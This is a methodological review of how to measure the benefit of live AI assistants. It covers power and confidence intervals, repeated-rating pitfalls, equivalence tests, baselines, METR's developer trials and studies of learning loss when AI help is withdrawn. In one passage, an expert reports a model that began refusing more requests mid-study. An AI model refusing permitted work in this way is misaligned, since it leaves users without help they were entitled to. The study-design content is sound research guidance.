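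The answer changes a great deal with the correlation:

| Correlation between a person's two scores | People needed to detect 0.17 points | Benefit that 24 people can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 370 | 0.68 points |
| 0.3 | about 260 | 0.57 points |
| 0.5 | about 190 | 0.48 points |
| 0.7 | about 115 | 0.38 points |
| 0.9 | about 40 | 0.22 points |

The true correlation was probably not very high. With four questions per quiz, one lucky guess raises a score by 25 percentage points, and most people scored near the top. A longer and harder quiz would probably have raised the correlation and left more room for improvement, and it may be cheaper than recruiting another hundred people.

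If the true benefit was 0.17 points and the correlation was 0.5, the study had roughly a one-in-six chance of finding it. With 24 people, a gap needs to exceed about 0.34 points to be significant, so any significant benefit the study found would have been at least twice the true one.

The observed gap is a rough estimate, so it is better to plan a study around the smallest benefit that would matter. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, suggests 0.4 standard deviations as a first guess for psychology. Detecting a benefit of that size takes more than 50 people even in a simple within-subject comparison, over twice as many as the StopGap study had.

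After a study, a *confidence interval*, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, is more informative than power. At a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for StopGap's effect on the quiz runs from about −0.18 to 0.51 points. StopGap may have slightly lowered scores, or it may have raised them by an average of about one more correct answer for every two people. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) calls a result inconclusive when its interval includes both zero and an effect large enough to matter. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many people.

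### Fourteen ratings from seven people

Researchers can collect more data by having each person do several tasks per condition. This helps less than recruiting more people, because one person's ratings tend to be similar.

ParseJargon's 14 ratings per condition came from seven people who each watched two talks. Song and colleagues compared the conditions with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired ratings by size and adds up the ranks of the differences in one direction. With seven pairs, the ranks add up to at most 28 (1 + 2 + ... + 7). Some of the reported sums are as high as 91, so the researchers must have treated the 14 viewings as separate pairs.

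But if Ben likes having definitions, he will probably rate both of his assisted talks higher, so the second rating adds little information. If two differences from the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the 14 differences contain about as much information as nine from different people. A test that treats all 14 as independent gives p-values that are too small.

With one averaged difference per person, the test could barely reach significance. If the definitions had no effect, each of the seven people's differences would be equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 2⁷ = 128 equally likely patterns. All seven differences have the same sign in only two of those patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/128, or about 0.016.

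The researchers also had to correct for making several comparisons, since each extra test is another chance of a false positive. They report 19 tests. If the definitions had no effect on anything and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 62%. These tests overlap, so the true chance is lower but still well above 5%.

Song and colleagues used the Holm-Bonferroni correction. For three comparisons, it multiplies the smallest p-value by three and the next by two, and leaves the largest unchanged. With seven pairs, the smallest possible p-value of 0.016 becomes 0.047, which is barely significant. If one person had changed slightly in the opposite direction, the corrected value would be at least 0.094. For the rise in confidence with personalised definitions, they report a corrected p-value of 0.0047, far smaller than seven pairs could produce.

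The effect on confidence may still be real. It was very large, and all seven people may well have felt more confident. But the published averages don't show whether all seven did, and the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

The simplest remedy is to average each person's ratings within a condition before testing. A *mixed-effects model* uses the data more fully. It estimates the assistant's benefit while accounting for how high or low each person usually rates. It can also account for differences between talks, so that high ratings due to an unusually clear speaker are not credited to the definitions. The model should also allow the benefit to vary between people. Otherwise, it will still treat Ben's two enthusiastic ratings as if they came from two people.

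Frattini and colleagues recommend such models because they can also include the effects of practice and order. Liu and Zhang suggest an ordinary regression with standard errors "clustered" by person, meaning the calculation treats each person's answers as a group. With any of these methods, a study of seven people still has a sample of seven, not 14, and the more complex methods become unreliable with so few people.

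Researchers can limit the number of tests by naming one main measure in advance and treating the rest as exploratory. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) follows this approach. Two groups of ten people worked through 12 database queries with different tools, and the main result comes from a single mixed-effects model of all the queries. The paper also tests each query separately, but only to show that the overall difference did not depend on one or two queries.

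### Showing that workload did not rise

Developers of live assistants often want to show that their assistant does not have some unwanted effect, such as making a task more tiring. A nonsignificant difference in workload does not show this, because the less data a study collects, the more likely it is to miss a real increase. Figliè and colleagues found that most of their comparisons of accuracy between a chatbot and a dashboard were inconclusive, and they warn that these "should not be read as evidence of equivalence".

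An *equivalence test* requires evidence that nothing meaningfully changed. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the conditions, and conclude that the conditions are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. If they are only worried about a rise, only the upper end of the interval has to stay below the margin.

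StopGap's workload ratings are an example, with a margin of 2 points on the 21-point scale and again assuming a correlation of 0.5. The interval for mental demand runs from about −2.5 to 0.9, so the data would rule out a 2-point rise, as they would for effort and feeling rushed. But the interval for stress or annoyance runs from −1.5 to 2.4, so a rise of slightly more than 2 points remains possible. If the assistant did not actually raise stress, the study would need about 50 people for an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point rise.

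So the data support Liu and colleagues' claim about workload better than a nonsignificant t-test can show, though not for all four items. With a margin of 2.5 points, stress would also pass, so researchers should choose the margin before they see the data. With a correlation of 0.3, the data could no longer rule out a 2-point rise in feeling rushed.

The same idea can set a stricter standard for claiming a benefit. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) sets a "region of practical equivalence" around zero and accepts that a way of communicating helped only if the whole interval for its effect lies above that region. A tiny improvement therefore doesn't count as a success, even if it is statistically clear.

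### When separate groups are better

A between-subject design, which uses a separate group for each condition, is better when the first condition is likely to change people in a lasting way. If an assistant teaches participants a technique, they will still know it when they are tested without the assistant. Separate groups are also better when there is only one suitable task, or when seeing both versions would reveal which one the researchers hope will do better.

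Sometimes researchers want to measure the lasting change itself. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* describes studies in which people solved one problem with an assistant and then another without it, because the researchers wanted to know what they could do alone afterwards. Swapping the order for half of them would have defeated that purpose. The researchers instead made the two problems similar, screened participants for their ability to use a chatbot, and controlled the assistant so that differences in the correctness of its answers would not distort the results.

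Comparing separate groups requires a much larger sample than testing the same people with and without the assistant. *Bloom* (2025), a study of an AI system for changing people's habits, had 54 participants. With that sample, it could reliably detect a change within people of 0.39 standard deviations, but a difference between its two groups had to be at least 0.78. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* puts the requirement at about 64 people per group for a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call medium. Samples of this size are realistic for an online study with a short task, but much harder to reach when a researcher has to sit with each participant for an hour.

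Researchers who are unsure can collect both tasks and also report the first one separately. Liu and Zhang point out that the first task of a counterbalanced study is a valid between-subject experiment, because no earlier task could have affected it. In a large study, a first-task result that differs sharply from the combined one suggests carryover. A study of StopGap's size would have only 12 people in each group for the first task, too few to reliably detect a benefit smaller than about one point on the quiz. The average score without StopGap was 3.25 out of 4, so the largest possible gain was 0.75.

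## Choosing what the assistant is compared with

An estimate of an assistant's benefit is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. In the ParseJargon study, the presenters' grades for relevance were 0.75 points higher with personalised definitions than with no support, but 0.04 points lower than with generic definitions. The first comparison tests whether definitions help, and the second tests whether it is worth tailoring them to the viewer.

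### Possible baselines

The simplest baseline is no help. In the headset study by Bellos and colleagues, the assistant improved beginners' success rates more over no help than over paper instructions. Which comparison matters more depends on the task. Someone applying a tourniquet may well have no instructions available, but most people making an unfamiliar dish have a recipe.

Researchers can instead let people use their normal tools, as Liu and colleagues did when they allowed web searches in StopGap's baseline. This is a good test of whether an assistant is worth adopting, but the baseline changes whenever people's habits do. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed gave the example of Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Programmers had simpler autocomplete software before Copilot, so even a study with a baseline "without AI" measures what the new tool adds to an older one.

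A generic version of the assistant is a useful baseline for testing one feature, as in the ParseJargon study, but it has to be a reasonable product. ParseJargon's generic version showed more than twice as many definitions as the personalised one, so some of the benefit credited to personalisation may have come from showing fewer definitions. A generic version limited to the ten hardest terms would have been a tougher and more informative baseline.

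Guidance designed by people was a natural baseline when software could rarely give good guidance by itself. In *Satori*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested an augmented-reality assistant that works out what the wearer is doing and shows the next step. For comparison, six professional designers had created guidance for the same four everyday tasks, and a hidden operator delivered it in a Wizard-of-Oz set-up. Sixteen people tried both and found Satori's guidance about as useful, understandable and well timed as the designers'.

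If that result holds, Satori saves designers from writing guidance for every new task. But a study with 16 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so Satori could be moderately worse without the study showing it. A tie also doesn't show that either kind of guidance helps, because the two would probably tie if people could do the tasks just as well unaided.

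People who already use an assistant often want to know whether a newer model is better than theirs. Hua (2026) studied this question in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, using an interruption in access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access for 19 days, and most Fable 5 users switched to the older Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. Hua tracked 297 of these developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5, to account for changes that affected everyone.

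With access to Fable 5, developers merged 1.4 percentage points more of their proposed code changes into a project within a week. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero. But these developers already merged 92.7% of their changes before Fable 5 came out, so even a perfect model could have added only about seven points. In a sample of 2,019 changes, authors merged their own changes 95% of the time, usually without anyone else's approval, so a merge rate like this one is weak evidence of whether the code got better. The estimate also measures the effect of having access to Fable 5 rather than using it, and after the ban developers named it in only about 27% of their changes.

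Researchers can also use past work as the baseline. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that code is as good and as concise as it was before. Others at METR disagree. A historical comparison doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but a company's staff and projects change over several years, and so does the amount of code that people write for the same job.

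Finally, researchers can compare a person who has an assistant with the model working alone. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a standard AI benchmark. It measured the accuracy of people alone, the model alone, and people who had chatted with the model.

When the models worked alone, GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model, by 25 percentage points. When people used them, the gap was 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 points if they tried the question themselves first. On the mathematics questions, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Chang and colleagues found two opposing effects. People often described the question less clearly than the benchmark does, which lowered the stronger model's score. But they also caught some of the models'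 mistakes, and the weaker model made more of them.

If only the answer matters, people would have done better to paste the whole mathematics question into GPT-4o and accept its reply. That conclusion doesn't apply to a jargon explainer, because the listener still needs to understand the talk, however well the model understands it. Testing a jargon explainer's model alone can only show whether its explanations are accurate enough to be worth displaying.

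### METR's studies of software developers

METR's work shows how quickly a baseline without AI can become impractical.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, AI could not make them look more productive just by leading them to write longer code or split their work into more pieces.

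When the researchers allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. When the researchers did not allow AI, developers could still use search engines, some of which use AI internally.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

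The trial measured the effect of being allowed to use AI rather than the effect of using it. Screen recordings show that developers did not use AI in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and a set of 54 recordings included three cases of developers using it when it was not allowed. Both made the two conditions more alike, so the effect of actually using AI may have been somewhat larger than 19%.

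Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left the assistant little to add, and they slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were also large, averaging over a million lines of code, and the AI often lacked unwritten knowledge about how they worked. The AI was not very reliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They were also too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it did not help. Much of this would not apply to a beginner or a new project, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising to such cases.

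The programmer Simon Willison raises a different objection, that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor. He suspects that AI tools take much longer to learn than people expect. The trial offers some evidence against this, because developers who already knew Cursor slowed down by a similar amount, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. But the trial had only 16 developers, so comparisons between subgroups are weak evidence, and some skills may take more than 50 hours to learn.

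METR started a larger study with newer tools in August 2025. It included 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
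| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimated effect of AI on the returning developers changed from a slowdown to a speedup, but both of the newer intervals include zero. More fundamentally, METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which the researchers had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

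A study can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save one hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two, for a total of 26 hours out of 100. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the study, the measured saving is only 10%.

For this reason, METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates how much larger. It puts METR's overall estimate at a 6% speed-up, and raises it to 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. The adjustment deliberately uses assumptions that favour a high figure, so 20% is better read as a plausible upper value than as a best guess.

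The follow-up had other problems. Developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while the agent ran, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how much documentation or testing they added, so the task times were not always comparable.

METR has since tried several methods that don't require people to work without AI. In a survey it published in May 2026, 349 technical workers reported that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts that the benefit is this large, and its first trial gives good reason for doubt, since the developers in that trial were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time. Earlier in 2026, METR also analysed 5,305 transcripts of its staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to see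 whether transcripts could at least put an upper limit on the gain.

People also do different tasks once they have AI, which complicates the comparison. METR distinguishes AI's effects on the tasks people did before, the tasks they do now, and the value of their work. For example, someone might use AI to make a chart in an hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. That looks like a tenfold speed-up, but without AI the person might never have made the chart, and it may be worth only a few minutes of their time.

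METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot in which every participant had AI assistance. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (training an existing AI model further) run faster. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

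This design solves several of the follow-up's problems. Participants can't hold back tasks if there is only one, and nobody has to give up AI. Counting only active working time should also make it easier to handle the periods when an agent is running.

This design makes the result much narrower. A script's speed is easy to measure, so a model can try many changes and keep whatever works, and a newer model's advantage might be smaller on work that is harder to check. Hua found almost no benefit from Fable 5 in developers' ordinary projects, although Hua compared it with Opus 4.8 and the merge rate had little room to rise. The pilot also can't show how much faster either model makes people than working alone. METR ran it mainly to try out the method and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its main papers.

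### Control groups that use AI anyway

The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed in summer 2025 had encountered similar problems in fields such as biology, medicine and cybersecurity. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised trials that compared people who had AI with a control group.

People in the control group may use AI even though they have agreed not to. An expert contrasted this with a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably can't get the drug, whereas anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Suppose AI raises the success rate at a task from 40% to 60%, and a quarter of the control group uses it with the same benefit. The control group then succeeds 45% of the time, so the study finds a benefit of 15 percentage points instead of 20. Participants who share an office or classroom can also pass on what they have learned from AI without breaking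 any rule.

The experts suggested lending the control group restricted laptops, blocking AI websites, monitoring what people use and keeping the groups apart. They also suggested an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without a penalty so that researchers can exclude their data. An amnesty is easy to run, and researchers at least learn how serious the problem was. But the participants who used AI may be those who found the task hardest, in which case excluding them would make the control group look better than it was and the assistant less useful. It is therefore better to prevent the control group from using AI than to correct for it afterwards, and prevention is much easier in an hour-long session on the researcher's computer than over several weeks of ordinary work.

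A model can also change during a study. One expert noticed that a model had started to refuse more requests, although its name had not changed. If an update reaches all participants at the same time, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result describes a mixture of two versions. If some participants finish before the update and others start after it, the update may cause some of the differences between them. The experts would like AI companies to guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem in the StopGap study by preparing all the explanations in advance, so they did not test whether the system could write good explanations live.

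The third difficulty is that people differ in how well they use AI. An expert at an AI company thought that complete beginners might gain little from a chatbot today but a lot after six months of practice. Testing the same people with and without the assistant does not remove this difference, because skill with AI affects only the assisted score. The experts recommend measuring this skill beforehand, then recruiting people at the relevant level, balancing the groups, or adjusting for skill in the analysis. Some researchers also train participants first. A few minutes of training can show people how to operate the assistant, but it probably won't teach them when to distrust an answer.

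### Whether to keep a baseline without AI

The main argument for comparing assistants with one another is that people actually choose between assistants. A developer in METR's follow-up compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People who still agree to work without AI are unusual, and their results may not apply to everyone else. They may also be worse at working unaided than they were before they had AI, which would make the assistant look better by comparison.

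Comparing two assistants also makes it easier to deal with people's expectations. Participants always know whether they have AI, and the experts thought this problem had no complete solution. But researchers can often hide which of two models a participant is using.

A study can show that an assistant makes people perform worse only if it includes a baseline without the assistant. If METR's 2025 study had compared Cursor with another AI editor, it might have found that experienced developers were 10% faster with one than the other, but it would not have shown that they were faster without either.

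A baseline that keeps moving can also hide large changes, which one of the experts called the "boiling frog" problem. If each of five successive models cuts the time for a task by 10% relative to the previous one, a small study of any single step would probably find no significant difference, yet the five steps together cut the time by 41%. Studies could miss a gradual decline in how much people understand of their own work in the same way.

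*modelling variation in the metr uplift study* argues that nobody is likely to repeat METR's measurements now that AI is so common in programming. This is probably right for studies of weeks of professional programming. Live help with a short task is easier to study, because few people would refuse to watch a three-minute talk without definitions, or keep their favourite talks out of a study to avoid watching them unaided. Researchers can therefore still include an unaided condition in most laboratory studies of live help, and they need one to claim that the help improves understanding.

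To claim that people should adopt the assistant, researchers also need a condition in which participants use their existing tools, which by now often include a chatbot. A third condition makes each session longer, or requires more participants if each person does only two of the three. In longer studies of real work, it makes sense to compare the new assistant mainly with the current one, and occasionally compare both with unaided work in a short, well-paid experiment. METR is considering short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, because more people might then agree to work without AI.

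## Measuring what people understood and what they kept

Even with a good baseline, a study can only find effects that its test can detect. Whether an assistant looks useful can depend on which test is used, and the result can reverse when people take the test without the assistant.

### Kinds of comprehension test

Multiple-choice quizzes are quick to mark, but people can guess. If someone knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, their expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A person who knows half the answers therefore averages 62.5%, and a 20-percentage-point difference in knowledge shrinks to 15 points on the quiz.

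Easy questions cause a *ceiling effect*, where most people score near the top with or without help, so the test can't detect an improvement. StopGap's quiz came close to this, and practical tasks can have the same problem. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026), 132 programming students each used one of four AI teaching assistants for three exercises. The average score was 2.98 out of 3, too high to show which assistant taught best. The researchers therefore also asked students to find one of the bugs again and explain how they had fixed it. That question left more room for differences, but the four groups did not differ significantly on it either.

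A quiz question can also repeat what the assistant said, as one of StopGap's did. One remedy is to write some questions about points the assistant explains and others about points only the speaker makes, and to report the two scores separately. If the assistant raises only the score on the points it explains, people have learned some definitions. If the score on the speaker's points falls, they were probably reading definitions instead of listening.

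Open questions ask people to explain something in their own words, which makes guessing much harder. Grading the answers requires a *rubric*, which sets out what earns each point, and a grader who does not know which condition an answer came from. Even without a label, an answer can reveal its condition by using the assistant's vocabulary. In *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, the lecture-notes study, two researchers independently graded a quarter of the open answers without knowing the condition, and reached 86.7% agreement. They then divided the remaining answers between them, and the paper does not report whether that grading was also blind. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an outside researcher who did not know which participants had used AI was hired to design three alternative grading procedures. Using alternative procedures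 can show whether a result depends on one team's way of marking.

In the ParseJargon study, speakers graded the takeaways that listeners wrote. These grades show whether a listener caught what the speaker considers important. To keep listeners from getting credit for copying terms from the screen, researchers could ask them to write the takeaway for somebody outside the field, without using any term the assistant defined.

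A *transfer* test asks people to apply what they learned to a new problem. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* distinguishes near transfer (to a similar task) from far transfer (to a very different one). Its participants solved a Connect Four or Othello puzzle with an assistant, then faced new positions that called for similar strategy but a different first move, so repeating the assistant's answer would not work. People who had explained their thinking to the assistant tended to play better alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), and people who had asked it for solutions tended to play worse (−0.22). The first correlation does not show that explaining helps, since better players may have more reasoning to explain.

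Transfer is the most convincing evidence of understanding, but a transfer test can miss narrow learning. Someone who learned what a microtubule does from a three-minute talk has gained something, even if they can't answer a new question about cell biology.

### When to give the test

A test taken with the assistant still available measures what the person and the assistant can do together. It is the right test for a claim that assistance improves people's work, but it is weak evidence of what they understood, because their answers may have come straight from the assistant.

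A test given just after the help ends measures what people have taken in, so it can support the claim that definitions helped them follow a talk, but not that they will remember any of it. To show that people learned something, researchers need to test them again days or weeks later. This is harder because some participants will not come back and others will have read about the topic in the meantime.

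Assistance can improve people's performance while they use it but leave them doing worse on a later test without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. Students with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than those without it, but 17% worse on the unaided exam that followed.

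Researchers also have to make sure that students don't get help on tests meant to be unaided. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) describes a study, published in 2020, of 648 students in two online courses. Average exam scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a webcam monitored the students than in earlier terms without monitoring. Chatbots have made copying much easier since then. In the study by Eastwood and colleagues, students had a week to finish, and 20 of the 132 admitted to using another chatbot.

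### AI notes during a lecture

The lecture-notes study tested people without and with their notes. Thirty students at the University of Michigan, who all had difficulty taking notes, watched three short lectures about large language models. They could not pause or replay the lectures. In every condition they could type their own notes and drag in material from the AI, but the conditions differed in how much of the work the AI did.

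After each lecture, participants had five minutes to answer two multiple-choice and three open questions from memory, and another five to revise their answers using their notes.

| Version | What the AI supplied | Score from memory | Score after revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | Structured notes every one to two minutes | 10.28 | 12.12 |
| Intermediate | A short summary about every 15 seconds | 13.88 | 15.29 |
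| Minimal | A transcript | 11.85 | 13.29 |

When answering from memory, people scored more than a standard deviation higher with the short summaries than with the structured notes. The researchers kept the lectures in a fixed order but used all six orders of the three versions across participants, so an easy lecture could not favour one version.

The structured notes helped slightly more with revision, adding 1.8 points compared with 1.4 for each of the others, but most of the gap was already there before anyone looked at their notes.

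The researchers think that people learn by selecting and rewording material, and that the automated version did too much of this for them. Participants edited 40% of the summaries they dragged into their notes, compared with 8% of the points from the structured notes. Their explanation is plausible, but the versions also differed in timing. A note that arrives up to two minutes late can't help anyone follow the current sentence, so the delay may account for some of the difference.

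Participants rated the automated notes higher than the transcript for improving their understanding (5.23 against 4.23 out of 7), yet they remembered less with them. The researchers also report that people preferred the automated version overall. Its usability ratings were clearly better than the transcript's but not significantly different from those of the short summaries, so people could have learned more without giving up much convenience.

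The study had no condition without AI because the researchers reasoned that participants could ignore it, and ten people did write all their own notes in the automated condition. Without that comparison, the results show that short summaries worked better than structured notes, but not that they worked better than taking notes without AI.

### Feeling that one understands

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared people's ratings of their own understanding with grades for their answers. The study asked 85 students and recent graduates to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. Each person used one of four chatbots: a standard one, one that asked users to explain the answer back, one that raised counterarguments, or one that gave hints. After each task, participants rated their understanding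 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded with a marking scheme.

People with the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but their answers averaged 1.90 out of 3. On the puzzle, they averaged 1.40 out of 4. People who had to explain the concept back rated their understanding lower (4.32), but their answers scored higher (2.36).

The 4.65 and the 1.90 are on scales with no common unit, so the gap between them does not by itself prove overconfidence. Someone can reasonably feel that they understand a concept well and still miss points in the marking scheme. The stronger evidence is that the people with lower ratings had higher grades, but it is limited because the grades for the concept did not differ significantly across the four chatbots (p = 0.16). The puzzle grades did differ significantly, and people with the hint-giving chatbot scored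 1.14 standard deviations higher than those with the standard one.

The standard chatbot also gave longer answers and lacked the summaries and quizzes that the other three offered. Answering quiz questions is good practice for a test, so the quizzes may explain part of the difference. The study can't show whether chatbots make people more overconfident than textbooks do, because everyone in it had a chatbot, including the standard group, which one passage of the paper describes as learning without AI support.

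### Help aimed at what a reader found difficult

*From Gaze to Guidance* (Danry, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) used separate questions for recall, definitions and transfer. The 36 participants wore eye-tracking glasses while reading one passage about inflation and another about plate tectonics, and talked to a voice assistant after each. In one condition, the assistant had an analysis of where the reader had paused or reread. In the other, it had to guess from the text alone what a reader might find hard.

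Participants recalled 96.3% of the facts with the gaze-aware assistant and 88.9% with the other assistant. Each passage had three recall questions, so the difference was eight correct answers among 36 people. Two more people answered the definition question correctly with the gaze-aware assistant (83.3% against 77.8%). On the transfer questions, which tested whether people could apply the concepts, participants scored 51.9% with the gaze-aware assistant and 49.1% with the other.

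Only the difference in recall is significant (p = 0.019), and a Holm-Bonferroni correction for the three tests would raise that p-value to 0.056. Recall scores were close to the maximum, as the researchers acknowledge, so the test may have understated the benefit. Scores on the transfer questions had plenty of room to improve but barely changed. However, the confidence interval runs from −10 to +16 percentage points, so a benefit large enough to matter is still possible.

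The assistant waited until people had finished reading, so its help was not strictly live. In pilot sessions it had interrupted them as they read, which frustrated them even when it had identified the right problem. Those pilots suggest that an assistant can correctly identify what somebody finds difficult and still explain it at a bad time.

### Three experiments on losing the assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from StopGap's, tested what happens when an AI assistant is suddenly taken away. Its three randomised experiments, with 1,222 people recruited online, compared participants who had used AI with participants who had worked alone from the start.

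In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, from simple ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 to problems with three steps. The AI group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so a participant could get the answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared, and both groups worked on three more problems alone. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and anyone could skip a problem.

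| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

On their project website, Liu, Christian and colleagues give 73% for the first control group.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Someone who was bad at fractions could solve three by copying from the AI, but not by working alone. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If everyone excluded had scored zero on the final problems, the averages would have been about 54% for the control group and 55% for the AI group.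 That assumption is extreme, but people who can't solve three practice problems are unlikely to do well on the final ones.

The researchers designed the second experiment to remove this problem. Everyone first solved three easy problems without help, and the researchers used those to decide whom to exclude. The two groups then lost similar shares of people, about 12% and 13%. The control group also had a sidebar, with worked solutions they had already seen, so both groups saw something disappear before the test. The gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6 (0.2 standard deviations) but remained statistically significant (p = 0.019). The smaller gap is the better estimate of the effect on fractions.

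Some differences between the groups remained. The instructions strongly encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, and encouraged the AI group to use the AI. One of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared during practice in both fraction experiments. The test therefore partly rewarded people for remembering a problem they had worked out themselves, which is a weaker sign of skill than solving a new one.

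In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. This difference doesn't establish that asking for answers was more harmful than asking for hints, because participants chose how to use the AI. Those who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although neither group had any help from AI. Most likely, the people who ignored the AI were better at fractions or more motivated. Self-selection may also account for some of the answer-seekers' lower score.

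The third experiment used multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts, with five for practice and three for the test. Five questions are too few to make anyone a much better reader, so lost practice is unlikely to explain the 13-point gap. The AI group may have put in less effort once the help was gone. The researchers suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, and that people who get help never find out what they can do alone. The experiments did not test either explanation directly.

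Skipped problems counted as unsolved, but giving up more often would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping was not significant.

All three experiments tested people within minutes of a short session in which the AI gave complete answers on request. They are good evidence of an immediate drop in performance. Liu, Christian and colleagues leave open whether the drop lasts until the next day or grows with months of use.

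### Other evidence on learning with AI

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fractions experiment, run with 704 people in August 2026. The assistant gave guidance by default and a full answer only if the user asked for one. On a later test of new problems, people who had practised with the assistant solved 62% and those who had practised alone solved 65%, a difference that was not significant.

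This result is more compatible with the earlier one than it seems. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from roughly −11 to +5 points, so a 6-point drop is well within it. Participants also requested full answers on only 18% of the problems, and the researchers had told them in advance that they would take the test alone.

Some of Maier and colleagues' participants also saw a short message after each problem about how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their own practice. The message roughly halved their odds of asking for a full answer and raised their odds of solving a test problem by about 50%. Awarding fewer points for answers obtained with more help had no detectable effect.

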